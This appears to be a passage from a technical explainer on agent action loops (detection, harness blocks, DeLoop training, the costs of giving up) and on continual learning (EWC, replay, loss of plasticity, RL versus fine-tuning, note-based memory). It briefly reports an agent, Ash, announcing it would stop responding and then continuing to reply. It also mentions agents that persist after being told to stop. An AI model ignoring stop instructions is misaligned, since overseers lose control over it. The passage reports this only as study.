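Most of the alternatives had only one run per task, so differences of less than about 5 percentage points in tasks solved may be due to chance.

The harness blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the block. Blocking is useful when running a call again would do harm, such as making a duplicate payment, but it doesn't reduce the model's work. It also barely changed the number of tasks solved, which suggests that running the same call twice didn't cause most of the failures.

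### Variation and false observations

More random word choice makes an agent's actions more varied but doesn't reliably end loops. In the table, more randomness was associated with both more loops and more solved tasks. In the joint evaluation, raising the randomness setting from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of different tool messages from Model E by about 142% and lowered its average score by about 39%. Many of the new actions were evidently no better than the ones they replaced.

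Zenkri and Brock (2026) found a case where false information helped in *Probing an Embodied LLM*. Their agent had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. On a real robot, OpenAI's o1 model solved 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts. It often misread the images, yet it reached that rate after 11 steps with ordinary images and after 15 with the exact description.

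A simulation with GPT-4o tested whether the misreadings were helping by reporting the opposite of an action's true outcome with a set probability. With no false reports, the agent solved 23.3% of trials. With 40% false reports, it solved roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as many, and its rate of action loops was about 26% lower. One possible explanation is that a failed push leaves the box unchanged, so the agent sees the same situation again and has no new reason to try something else.

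The evidence that fewer loops caused the improvement is weak. Zenkri and Brock defined a loop as any sequence of at least three actions that occurred twice in a trial, and the loop rate correlated at −0.69 with the success rate. But opening the box ends the trial, so successful trials leave less time for repetition. An agent that chose among four parts at random for 20 steps would also repeat some three-action sequence in most trials. The researchers acknowledge that both models are now old.

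Even if the explanation is right, false reports would be dangerous in most real work, because an agent told that a successful payment failed may pay again. A harness could probably get much of the benefit without false reports by blocking an action that has just failed until something else changes.

### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop trains the model instead of intervening during a run. A program searches recorded runs for a call that repeats an earlier call and result, then finds the first later action that is different and not part of a loop. In one run, the agent kept searching a grid for an unvisited server and getting the same one, because it had not marked that server as visited. The repeated search and the later marking formed a training pair. Training makes the second action in a pair more likely than the first in the situation just before the repetition. Nobody has to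 judge which action is better or whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs.

After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs instead of 57.3% and needed less than a third as many steps, but the share of tasks it solved hardly changed. Success rose more in larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. These gains recovered most of what the larger models had lost through summarising, but did not put them ahead of untrained models with their full histories.

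Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, so Chen and colleagues also compared runs at the same stage. Between the eleventh and fifteenth steps, 7.0% of the trained model's actions were loops, compared with 32.8% for the untrained one, so shorter runs did not fully explain the reduction. Training on random preferred and rejected actions, as a control, did not reduce loops.

Part of the change, however, comes from the agent finishing sooner. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, both versions solved 30.1%, but the untrained one took 13 steps. A version with stronger training looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took just 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3%. An agent that answers immediately cannot loop, so a low loop rate is hard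 to interpret without the success rate.

The benefits also varied outside CodeGym. The version with examples from other tasks cut loops on AppWorld from 73.7% to 40.9% of runs, but success fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5% and success from 3.5% to 1.5%. The untrained agent already failed nearly all these tasks, and reducing loops did not give it the skills to solve them.

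### When repetition is useful

An agent that checks a delivery every hour and gets the answer "in transit" would wrongly count as looping under DeLoop's definition. A detector that compares exact fingerprints will miss a real loop if each result includes the current time, because no two results will be identical.

Looser matching would catch more loops but cause many false alarms. Chen and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates, such as calls with slightly different arguments, and found them in 77.9% of tasks with summarised histories. With full histories, near-duplicates were more common in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed, so they often seem to be part of normal work.

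Training can discourage useful repetition too. The researchers separated repeated calls that returned the same result from useful ones that returned something new. After DeLoop training, useful repetitions fell from about 1.6 per task to 0.3, though their share of all repetitions rose from 29.9% to 69.8% because the other kind fell even more. The drop may matter little in CodeGym, where success held steady, but an agent that rarely rechecks a system it monitors for months could miss a change.

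People also raise false alarms. Before the planned experiments with Ash and Flux, their owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Someone therefore has to define progress for the particular task before a detector can identify a loop:

| Task | Progress | Reason to suspect a loop |
|---|---|---|
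| Waiting for a delivery | The promised date gets closer | The date has passed and the agent only keeps checking |
| Patrolling a building | Each door gets a check every hour | The guard repeats part of the route and misses other doors |
| Repairing a program | More tests pass than ever before | Many steps pass without a new record |
| Searching an archive | The agent reads new documents | It keeps opening documents it has read |

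### Persistence and giving up

An agent that avoids loops by quitting at the first obstacle is not much use. How long it should persist depends on the chance that another attempt will work. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible, and each attempt at a possible task has a 10% chance of success. The chance that a task is possible falls to 26% after 10 failures and 11% after 20. If an attempt costs 10 cents and success is worth $10, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 1%, so the agent should stop after 21 failures. An agent that keeps going after a person tells it to stop is a different problem, mainly one of control.

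In the joint evaluation, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs under the standard instructions, while Model E did so in less than 10%. On failed tasks from Cybench, the harder set of exercises, Model E used up its token budget about 81% of the time, compared with 19% for Model F. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens led to almost no further successes.

Model E still solved more tasks, with 67.5% against 56.5% on the easier set, InterCode, and 10.5% against 8.2% on Cybench. This doesn't show that persistence helps, because the models differ in ability and the extra tokens achieved so little. Starting again may be a better use of those tokens. In ten separate attempts at each InterCode task, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and Model E did so for 49%. An agent that ends a hopeless run early has more of its budget left for a fresh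 attempt, provided the failed run has done no lasting damage.

An agent's decision to give up takes effect only if the harness acts on it. During a dispute with researchers, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it replied whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues explain that it had no way to filter incoming messages or stop processing them. An agent needs a command that ends its work, including any background scripts it has started.

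## Continual learning: gaining new skills without losing old ones

Training Qwen3-8B to avoid loops also made it repeat useful checks less often. Any change to a network's weights can affect abilities that nobody meant to change, and the weights of a system that learns for years change many times.

Continual learning is learning from a sequence of experiences in a way that acquires new abilities, retains old ones and keeps the system able to learn more. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) defines it as learning consecutive tasks without forgetting earlier ones, which covers only the first two requirements. The third is separate because a network can learn and retain a hundred tasks and then be unable to learn another.

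Suppose a bookkeeping agent has to handle the tax forms of one more country each month. Several things it might do resemble continual learning but fall short of it:

- **One-off fine-tuning** trains a finished model further on one new set of data. This may teach it the new forms, but it includes no check that the model can still fill in the old ones or learn the next ones.
- **Looking up** the instructions in a database helps only while the text is in the context. The model itself is no better at the forms afterwards.
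- **Adapting within a conversation** lets the agent follow a user's correction for the rest of a session. In the next session it makes the same mistake again.

In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a change to a system as continual learning only if it lasts. Extra computation on one question usually doesn't count, because the system is the same afterwards. Lasting changes outside the model, such as stored notes, do count, but the classic difficulties arise when training changes the weights.

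### Forgetting with two weights

A network's loss on a task is a number for how wrong its answers are. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces it fastest. Suppose a network has only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and two tasks to learn:

Loss on task A = (*w*₁ − 1)²

Loss on task B = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)²

Training on A from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), where the loss on A is zero. If the network then trains only on B, both weights fall at the same rate, because they affect the loss on B equally, and training stops at (0.5, −0.5). The loss on B has dropped from 1 to zero, but the loss on A has risen from zero to 0.25, because nothing in the training on B kept it low.

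Training could have avoided this harm by keeping *w*₁ at 1 and lowering only *w*₂. It would then have ended at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. Large networks have so many weights that a solution to a new task often lies close to the solution to the old one, but ordinary training isn't designed to find it. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

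### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed holding each weight near its old value, more firmly the more it matters to the old task. They called the method elastic weight consolidation (EWC), because it works as if a spring tied each weight to its old value. While the network learns task B, training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_B(*θ*) + Σᵢ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*\*_A,ᵢ)²

Here *L*_B is the loss on task B, *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*\*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A, and *λ* sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. *F*ᵢ, the weight's importance to task A, comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. Near a solution, the Fisher information equals the curvature of the loss.

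In the example, the curvature of A's loss is 2 for *w*₁ and 0 for *w*₂, so the formula becomes (*w*₁ + *w*₂)² + *λ*(*w*₁ − 1)². Its minimum is at (1, −1) for any positive *λ*. If the springs were equally stiff, with both importances at 2 and *λ* at 1, training would end at (2/3, −1/3), with a loss of 0.11 on each task. Raising *λ* to 10 would nearly preserve A, with a loss of 0.007, but leave B mostly unlearned, with a loss of 0.69.

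Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task, and with equal springs it had too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned new tasks and kept the old ones. In another test, agents switched between ten Atari games, and human-level play on all ten would earn the maximum total score of 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly poorer learning of new tasks.

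EWC can't help if two tasks conflict. If B required *w*₁ to be 0, no setting would solve both, and *λ* would only determine which task the network did worse on. EWC also rates each weight's importance separately. After training on B, it would rate both weights as important and resist raising one while lowering the other by the same amount, even though that change wouldn't hurt performance on B.

Conflicts between tasks in large models may come partly from learning the tasks one after another. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, trained one copy of a 3-billion-weight Llama model to write summaries and another to complete code. The two copies relied on largely different weights. When a single copy learned both tasks in turn, the weights that mattered for each task overlapped much more, so a change made for one task was more likely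 to disrupt the other.

### Replay and separate modules

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. In the two-weight network, training on A and B together minimises (*w*₁ − 1)² + (*w*₁ + *w*₂)², which again leads to (1, −1). Replay requires no estimate of which weights are important, because any change that harms A raises the loss directly.

Replay requires keeping old data and training on it again. Suppose a system has learned 100 tasks from 1,000 examples each and has kept 20 from each. To learn the next task, it trains on 1,000 new examples and 2,000 old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks for this reason. Privacy rules may also require deleting old records. Some systems generate artificial examples instead, but these can contain mistakes, which replay then reinforces. Replay also protects only the skills that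 its examples cover.

Separate modules avoid the conflict by giving each task its own weights and freezing the rest. A common form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large matrix of weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 needs 65,536 new weights, or 0.4% of the original number. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, compares this to adding a sticky note to a cookbook, and says no reasonable number of notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

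With one module per task, storage grows with the number of tasks, and the system has to choose the right module for each request. A bookkeeping agent with a perfect module for German forms will still fail on a German form if it picks the Austrian module. Requests that need two modules at once are even harder to handle, and improving one module doesn't improve the others. Sharing one adapter between all tasks removes these problems, but training on later tasks can then overwrite what the adapter learned from earlier ones.

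### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Let *a*ᵢ,ⱼ be a system's accuracy on task *i* after it has trained on task *j*, and let *K* be the number of tasks. Two common measures are

Average accuracy = (1/*K*) Σ *a*ᵢ,ₖ, over all *K* tasks

Backward transfer = (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ (*a*ᵢ,ₖ − *a*ᵢ,ᵢ), over all tasks except the last

The subscript *K* means "after the final task". Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the system learned it. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means later training improved earlier skills on average.

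*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a sequence of 15 language tasks, using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The replay methods kept 2% of each task's training data. The paper's own method, also called FOREVER, decides when to replay data based on how far the model's weights have moved, and penalises movement away from their old values. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two using the definitions above.

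| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Accuracy just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0% | −17.5 points | 52% |
| EWC | 44.8% | −13.8 points | 58% |
| Simple replay | 65.1% | −11.4 points | 76% |
| FOREVER | 69.4% | −5.0 points | 74% |
| Training on all tasks together | 77.8% | – | – |

Simple replay ended 29 points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was already 23 points ahead just after learning each task, so less forgetting explains only a small part of its lead. This is surprising because nothing in ordinary fine-tuning limits learning of the newest task. The old examples may have helped with new tasks, or the researchers may not have tuned the fine-tuning baseline well.

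Average accuracy and backward transfer can both hide the loss of a critical skill. Suppose a hospital robot has learned ten tasks. After the last one, its accuracy on eight of the nine earlier tasks has risen from 80% to 90%, but its accuracy at recognising an emergency stop signal has dropped from 98% to 20%. It scores 90% on the newest task. Its average accuracy is 83% and its backward transfer is +0.2 points, so neither measure shows that the robot has become dangerous. Reporting the largest drop on any single task, here 78 points, would reveal the loss, as would setting a minimum score for each critical skill.

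A system that learns nothing has a backward transfer of zero, so this measure is also useless without a score for new learning.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also gradually become worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They took 1,000 classes of picture and gave a network one pair at a time to tell apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures for each pair and then took a test on 200 others, repeating this for 2,000 tasks.

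The tasks didn't get harder, and the researchers tested the network only on the newest one, so forgetting couldn't lower the score directly. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which is much simpler and has no hidden layers. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Guessing would score 50%, so the network was still learning, though much less well than at first.

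In a second test, a larger network learned to recognise 100 classes of picture, with five added at a time. It kept training on the old classes, so this test also measured learning rather than forgetting. At first the network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100.

The same can happen in an unchanging environment. A simulated four-legged robot on an unchanging floor improved its walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The robot's own behaviour had changed the data it learned from.

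Part of the explanation is that units in the network stop responding. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so training doesn't update those weights. Dohare and colleagues found that many units became inactive in this way and that others became near-duplicates of each other.

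Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. For each unit, it keeps a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally gives the unit with the lowest average new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't initially affect the network's output. A new unit can't be reset again for a set number of updates, since it would otherwise immediately rank last. In the second test, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, and the network kept up with one trained from scratch.

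Continual backpropagation does not protect against forgetting. Each update multiplies an idle unit's average usefulness by 0.99, so only 0.004% is left after 1,000 updates. A unit that recognises a rare emergency could therefore look useless and lose its weights. The experiments would not have revealed this, because they either tested only the newest task or kept training on the old ones.

Random resets are an effective way to maintain plasticity, but they may not be necessary. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in training, but their own results make this doubtful. On the ImageNet tasks, pulling all weights towards zero, with no added randomness, was enough for the network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks, though it worked less well for the walking robot. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*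 (2023) instead pulls weights towards their initial random values and reports accuracy similar to continual backpropagation's on new test pictures.

In the ImageNet test, the researchers also helped the network by resetting its final layer each time the task changed. A deployed system often gets no signal that its task has changed. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) removed the reset in its version of the test. It traces the problem to the shape of the loss at the start of a new task, where few directions remain in which changing the weights makes much difference.

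Forgetting and loss of plasticity can also occur together. In *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a simple network went through 1,000 digit-recognition tasks, forgetting old tasks and becoming somewhat worse at learning new ones. Holding weights firmly near their old values or replaying old data often would help with forgetting but do little for the loss of plasticity.

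### Learning from the model's own answers

Several studies since 2025 have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in language models than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that somebody else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

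In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated older tests, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with large losses on those tests.

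Reinforcement learning may change a model less than copying examples does, because a question often has many acceptable answers and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose a model has to name an even digit. It answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. If reinforcement learning removes the odd digits and raises the probabilities of both correct answers in proportion, the model answers "4" 86% of the time and "8" 14%. If the model instead learns to copy examples that always give "8", it has to stop answering "4". Both versions score 100%, but the second has changed much more.

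The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures such a change. If *π*₀(*y*) is the old probability of an answer *y* and *π*(*y*) the new one, then

KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

This gives 0.36 for the first version and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores reaches whichever perfect solution has the smallest divergence of this kind. In their experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the same divergence with *π* and *π*₀ swapped. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image network, but only 71% for the language models.

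The choice of answers seems to matter more than the learning algorithm. The small network forgot even less with supervised training, using labels chosen to minimise the divergence, than with reinforcement learning. Penalising wrong answers made little difference.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. The reduced forgetting does not seem to come mainly from the penalty that many reinforcement learning methods include for moving away from the original model. Removing the penalty made little difference in most of their tests, and Shenfeld and colleagues had not used one.

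Chen and colleagues also found the opposite result in a simple case. They represented a model's answers as one or two bell curves along a line and trained it to cover a new region. With one curve, reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old region, while supervised training lost 0.64. With two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first almost intact, while supervised training lost 0.12 of the old overlap. They consider two curves closer to a real language model. The example illustrates how reinforcement learning's advantage could arise, but it is far too simple to show that the advantage arises this way in a real language model.

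A developer can get some of the benefit without full reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had a model generate new answers before each pass through the training data, then ran supervised training on the correct ones. This substantially reduced forgetting, but generating answers only once, at the start, was not enough. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes another approach, in which a copy of the model that can see a worked example corrects the answers of a copy that can't. This needs no separate score, which helps with tasks such as letter writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

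A model learns slowly from its own answers when almost none of them are good. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of eight answers contains a correct one only 0.08% of the time. Supplied examples can teach such a skill much faster. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that a 3-billion-weight model learned more slowly with reinforcement learning, although this method preserved more of the internal connections behind earlier skills. According to the paper, KL divergence may not fully predict forgetting.

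### Reinforcement learning still forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest counter-evidence in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that some earlier tests used data released years before the models, whose original training may have included it, making it easier to retain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five newer tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

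| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after the last task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the old model | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| GSPO, a later form | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| CPO, the researchers' own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

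The model clearly forgot under reinforcement learning, but it lost much less than under supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't contradict the earlier finding. The penalty helped in this model, although Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tested.

They suggest it might fail because the penalty usually limits how much the model's answers change on the new task, while forgetting depends on how much they change on the old ones. A model could answer new navigation questions almost as before but answer old medical questions differently. They prove that a small change in the answers to the old task's questions guarantees a small loss on that task. A small change on the new task guarantees this only if the tasks are similar, which may limit how far the rule found by Shenfeld and colleagues applies.

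CPO is related to EWC. It treats the weights that changed most during earlier tasks as important and keeps them near their old values. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

The averages in this study also hide losses on individual tasks. GRPO raised the average over the five tasks from 34.5% before training to 48.5%, but navigation fell from 20.8% to 15.3%, even though the model had trained on it. CPO raised the average on 11 outside tests from 59.5% to 64.3%. But its score on one of them, RealworldQA, which tests understanding of real scenes, dropped from 68.2% to 49.4%, so a robot that relies on that ability would be worse off with CPO even though it has the best average.

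Results for robots and agents are mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when large robot models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, but forgetting returned when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning. *TSRL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, describes forgetting as a practical concern with reinforcement learning. It cites a training scheme whose designers had to remove overlapping tasks between stages to prevent interference.

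### Weight updates in large models today

As Transformer explains, companies normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. To teach the model itself something lasting, developers train and release a new version, usually mixing old data into the training.

Continued training can work well for adding knowledge in bulk. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models of up to 10 billion weights trained on large new collections of text and lost almost no performance on the old kind, because the training replayed a small share of old text and used a suitable learning rate. Later training on narrower tasks is riskier because it can weaken reasoning, reading comprehension and instruction following, and can cause harmful changes in behavior.

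Some apparent forgetting is recoverable. In work that Hou and colleagues review, part of the drop in performance occurred because a model stopped applying knowledge it still had, and freezing the lower layers largely prevented this. An operator may be able to restore access to such a skill with a little further training, but recovering lost knowledge requires the original data.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. Published experiments are still far from matching the conditions of a system that learns for years. Feng and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights on at most 15 tasks, and Luo and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights on five. An agent that learned one skill a day would pass 15 in just over two weeks. Nobody has tested a large language model on anything like the 2,000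 tasks that exposed the loss of plasticity in small networks, and Dohare and colleagues considered such a systematic study too expensive. In their experiments, smaller networks lost more plasticity than larger ones, but even the largest lost some.

Transformer also describes Google's Titans design, which keeps the main model frozen and lets a small memory module change its own weights whenever something unexpected happens. Freezing the main model limits the damage an update can do, but the module can still forget, and it has less room than the main model for what it learns.

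Developers can undo a bad update by restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights, but this also discards everything the system has learned since. If a bookkeeping agent lost its German tax skills in March and nobody noticed until June, restoring the February weights would recover those skills but erase what the agent had since learned about other countries' taxes. The developers would then have to train it on those countries again, which they could do only if they had kept the data.

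## Whether a deployed system must keep learning, and in what form

Training a network on something new can damage what it learned earlier, so an operator needs a good reason to let a system keep learning after release. The usual argument is that the world contains more than any system can represent and also changes, so a fixed approximation of it becomes less accurate over time. If this is right, a system that runs for years has to keep learning.

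### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, call the first premise the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it in a March 2023 talk, which Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarises, and he and Sutton published it in 2024. He argued that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent couldn't represent the best way to act even with unlimited data. He concluded only that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are a promising approach to such problems.

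Continued learning can help a small enough agent even in a world that never changes. Suppose a delivery robot has room for only one number, its estimate of how long a delivery takes. Deliveries always take 10 minutes in the old town and 30 in the suburbs. A fixed estimate of 20 is always wrong by 10 minutes. A robot that keeps learning is wrong by 20 minutes for its first ten deliveries in a new district and then correct. If it makes 100 deliveries before changing district, its average error is only 2 minutes. If it changes district every 15 deliveries, its average error is 13 minutes, and it would do better with the fixed estimate. A robot that can store two numbers and tell the districts apart doesn't need to keep learning.

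This suggests that larger systems might outgrow the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises Javed and Sutton's answer that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. It contrasts this with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that larger models trained on more tasks converge on the same representation of reality. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, a large enough model might cope with new situations without further training.

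In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) construct a mathematical setting in which an agent, however large, is always smaller than its environment because the agent is part of that environment. Any agent that stops learning there is suboptimal. But the agent's goal here is to keep adapting its behaviour, and the paper measures success by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning can't do well on this measure, so the result doesn't carry over to a machine with another goal, such as keeping a tank full.

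### A pump, a spacecraft and an office assistant

A controller that switches a pump on when the water in a tank falls to 2 metres and off when it reaches 4 does not need to keep learning. The world is far larger than the controller can represent, but the controller needs only the water level. As the pump wears, or when people use more water in summer, the rule still works because it responds to the measured level, and the pump runs for longer. If people use more water than the pump can deliver, the tank will run dry, and learning will not prevent that.

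Engineers know the laws of motion very well, but a fixed model of a spacecraft loses accuracy as thrusters weaken and sensors drift. Some problems are also unexpected, as when files filled the Spirit rover's memory. Engineers can often measure changes in the spacecraft from Earth and send corrected values. The spacecraft has to adapt by itself when a problem develops faster than signals can travel, and a command takes more than four hours to reach Pluto. Even then, it may only have to re-estimate a few numbers, such as the thrust of each engine.

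All three premises apply to an office assistant. Prices, staff and customers change. Much of what the assistant needs to know, such as which manager wants to see every contract, is known only in that office, so its developer could not have included it in the training data.

The argument therefore holds for only some systems. It shows that someone or something must update those systems, but not that they must update themselves or that their weights must change.

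### Retraining, long contexts and stored notes

Developers can retrain a model from time to time, but it will go out of date between releases. If 2% of the facts an office assistant needs change every week and a new model comes out every 12 weeks, more than a fifth of the model's information about them will be out of date just before each release. A general release also won't include the office's private information.

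A long context is faster to update. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to Transformer. An assistant that takes in 20,000 tokens a day would fill that window in 100 days, and it might make more mistakes well before then, as models did in the running-total experiment.

Stored notes last longer and take little effort to write. They work well for facts, such as a customer's dislike of phone calls. Skills, such as telling a serious complaint from a routine one, are harder to write down. The agent also still has to find the right note and apply it.

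Some commentators think such workarounds will be enough. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

### Predictions about when it will be solved

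The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed on Patel's podcast several months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas then predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

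Sutton considers the term "continual learning" redundant. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that "all learning is continual". The firm's summary also reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, although the published method doesn't protect old skills. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in whether deployed systems must keep learning.

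In March 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that AI systems stop learning after release because people choose all the data and do all the retraining. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes their proposed design, in which System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides which of the two to use and what to pay attention to. They suggest developing System M over millions of simulated lifetimes, which would take a lot of computing power.

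Douglas's prediction is hard to judge because "satisfying" is vague, but work published in October 2026 doesn't support it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent memory, states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents with fixed weights, the best agent failed more than half of its assignments. A company could still have a better method that it hasn't published.

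### Learning without changing the weights

An agent with fixed weights learns by changing what its harness stores. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes this with an update rule. If *θ* stands for the weights, *s*ₙ for the stored state after *n* updates and *e*ₙ for new experience, then

(*θ*, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

The procedure *U*ₙ changes only *s*. In practice, the model often carries out part of it by writing or editing notes. Suppose an office assistant uploads a hotel receipt to an expenses website, which rejects it. The assistant can learn from this in four steps:

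1. It records what happened, including the file's size and the error message.
2. It tries a smaller file, which works, and extracts a lesson: "Compress receipts to under 5 megabytes before uploading."
3. A month later, the harness finds this note and adds it to the context before the next upload.
4. When the website raises its limit to 20 megabytes, the assistant corrects the note. If the company stops using the website, it deletes the note.

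*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends checking whether a lesson is still in storage, whether the agent can find it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it improves the result. Each of these steps can fail separately. For example, a lesson may be intact but rank so low in the memory search that the agent never sees it, which the review calls functional forgetting.

Deleting notes matters because old ones compete with new ones for the agent's attention. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that small agents in general must take in, keep and discard the right information. Notes have a big advantage over network weights here, because a person can read and delete a single note, whereas finding and removing a single lesson from the weights is very hard.

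### How a wrong lesson spreads

Suppose the assistant misunderstands the rejected upload and writes a note that the website doesn't accept foreign receipts. From then on, it emails foreign receipts to an accountant instead of uploading them, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the note. The accountant processes the emails, which looks like success, and the assistant writes a second note saying that email is the right way to submit foreign expenses. Deleting only the first note is no longer enough, as with any false note that other notes depend on.

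A harness can limit this by storing the evidence with each lesson. If the lesson "the website rejects foreign receipts" is stored with the note "one upload of a 7-megabyte foreign receipt failed", the agent can later see that the file's size may have caused the failure. The agent can also retest old lessons from time to time, if a failed test would do no harm.

### The Continual Learning Exam

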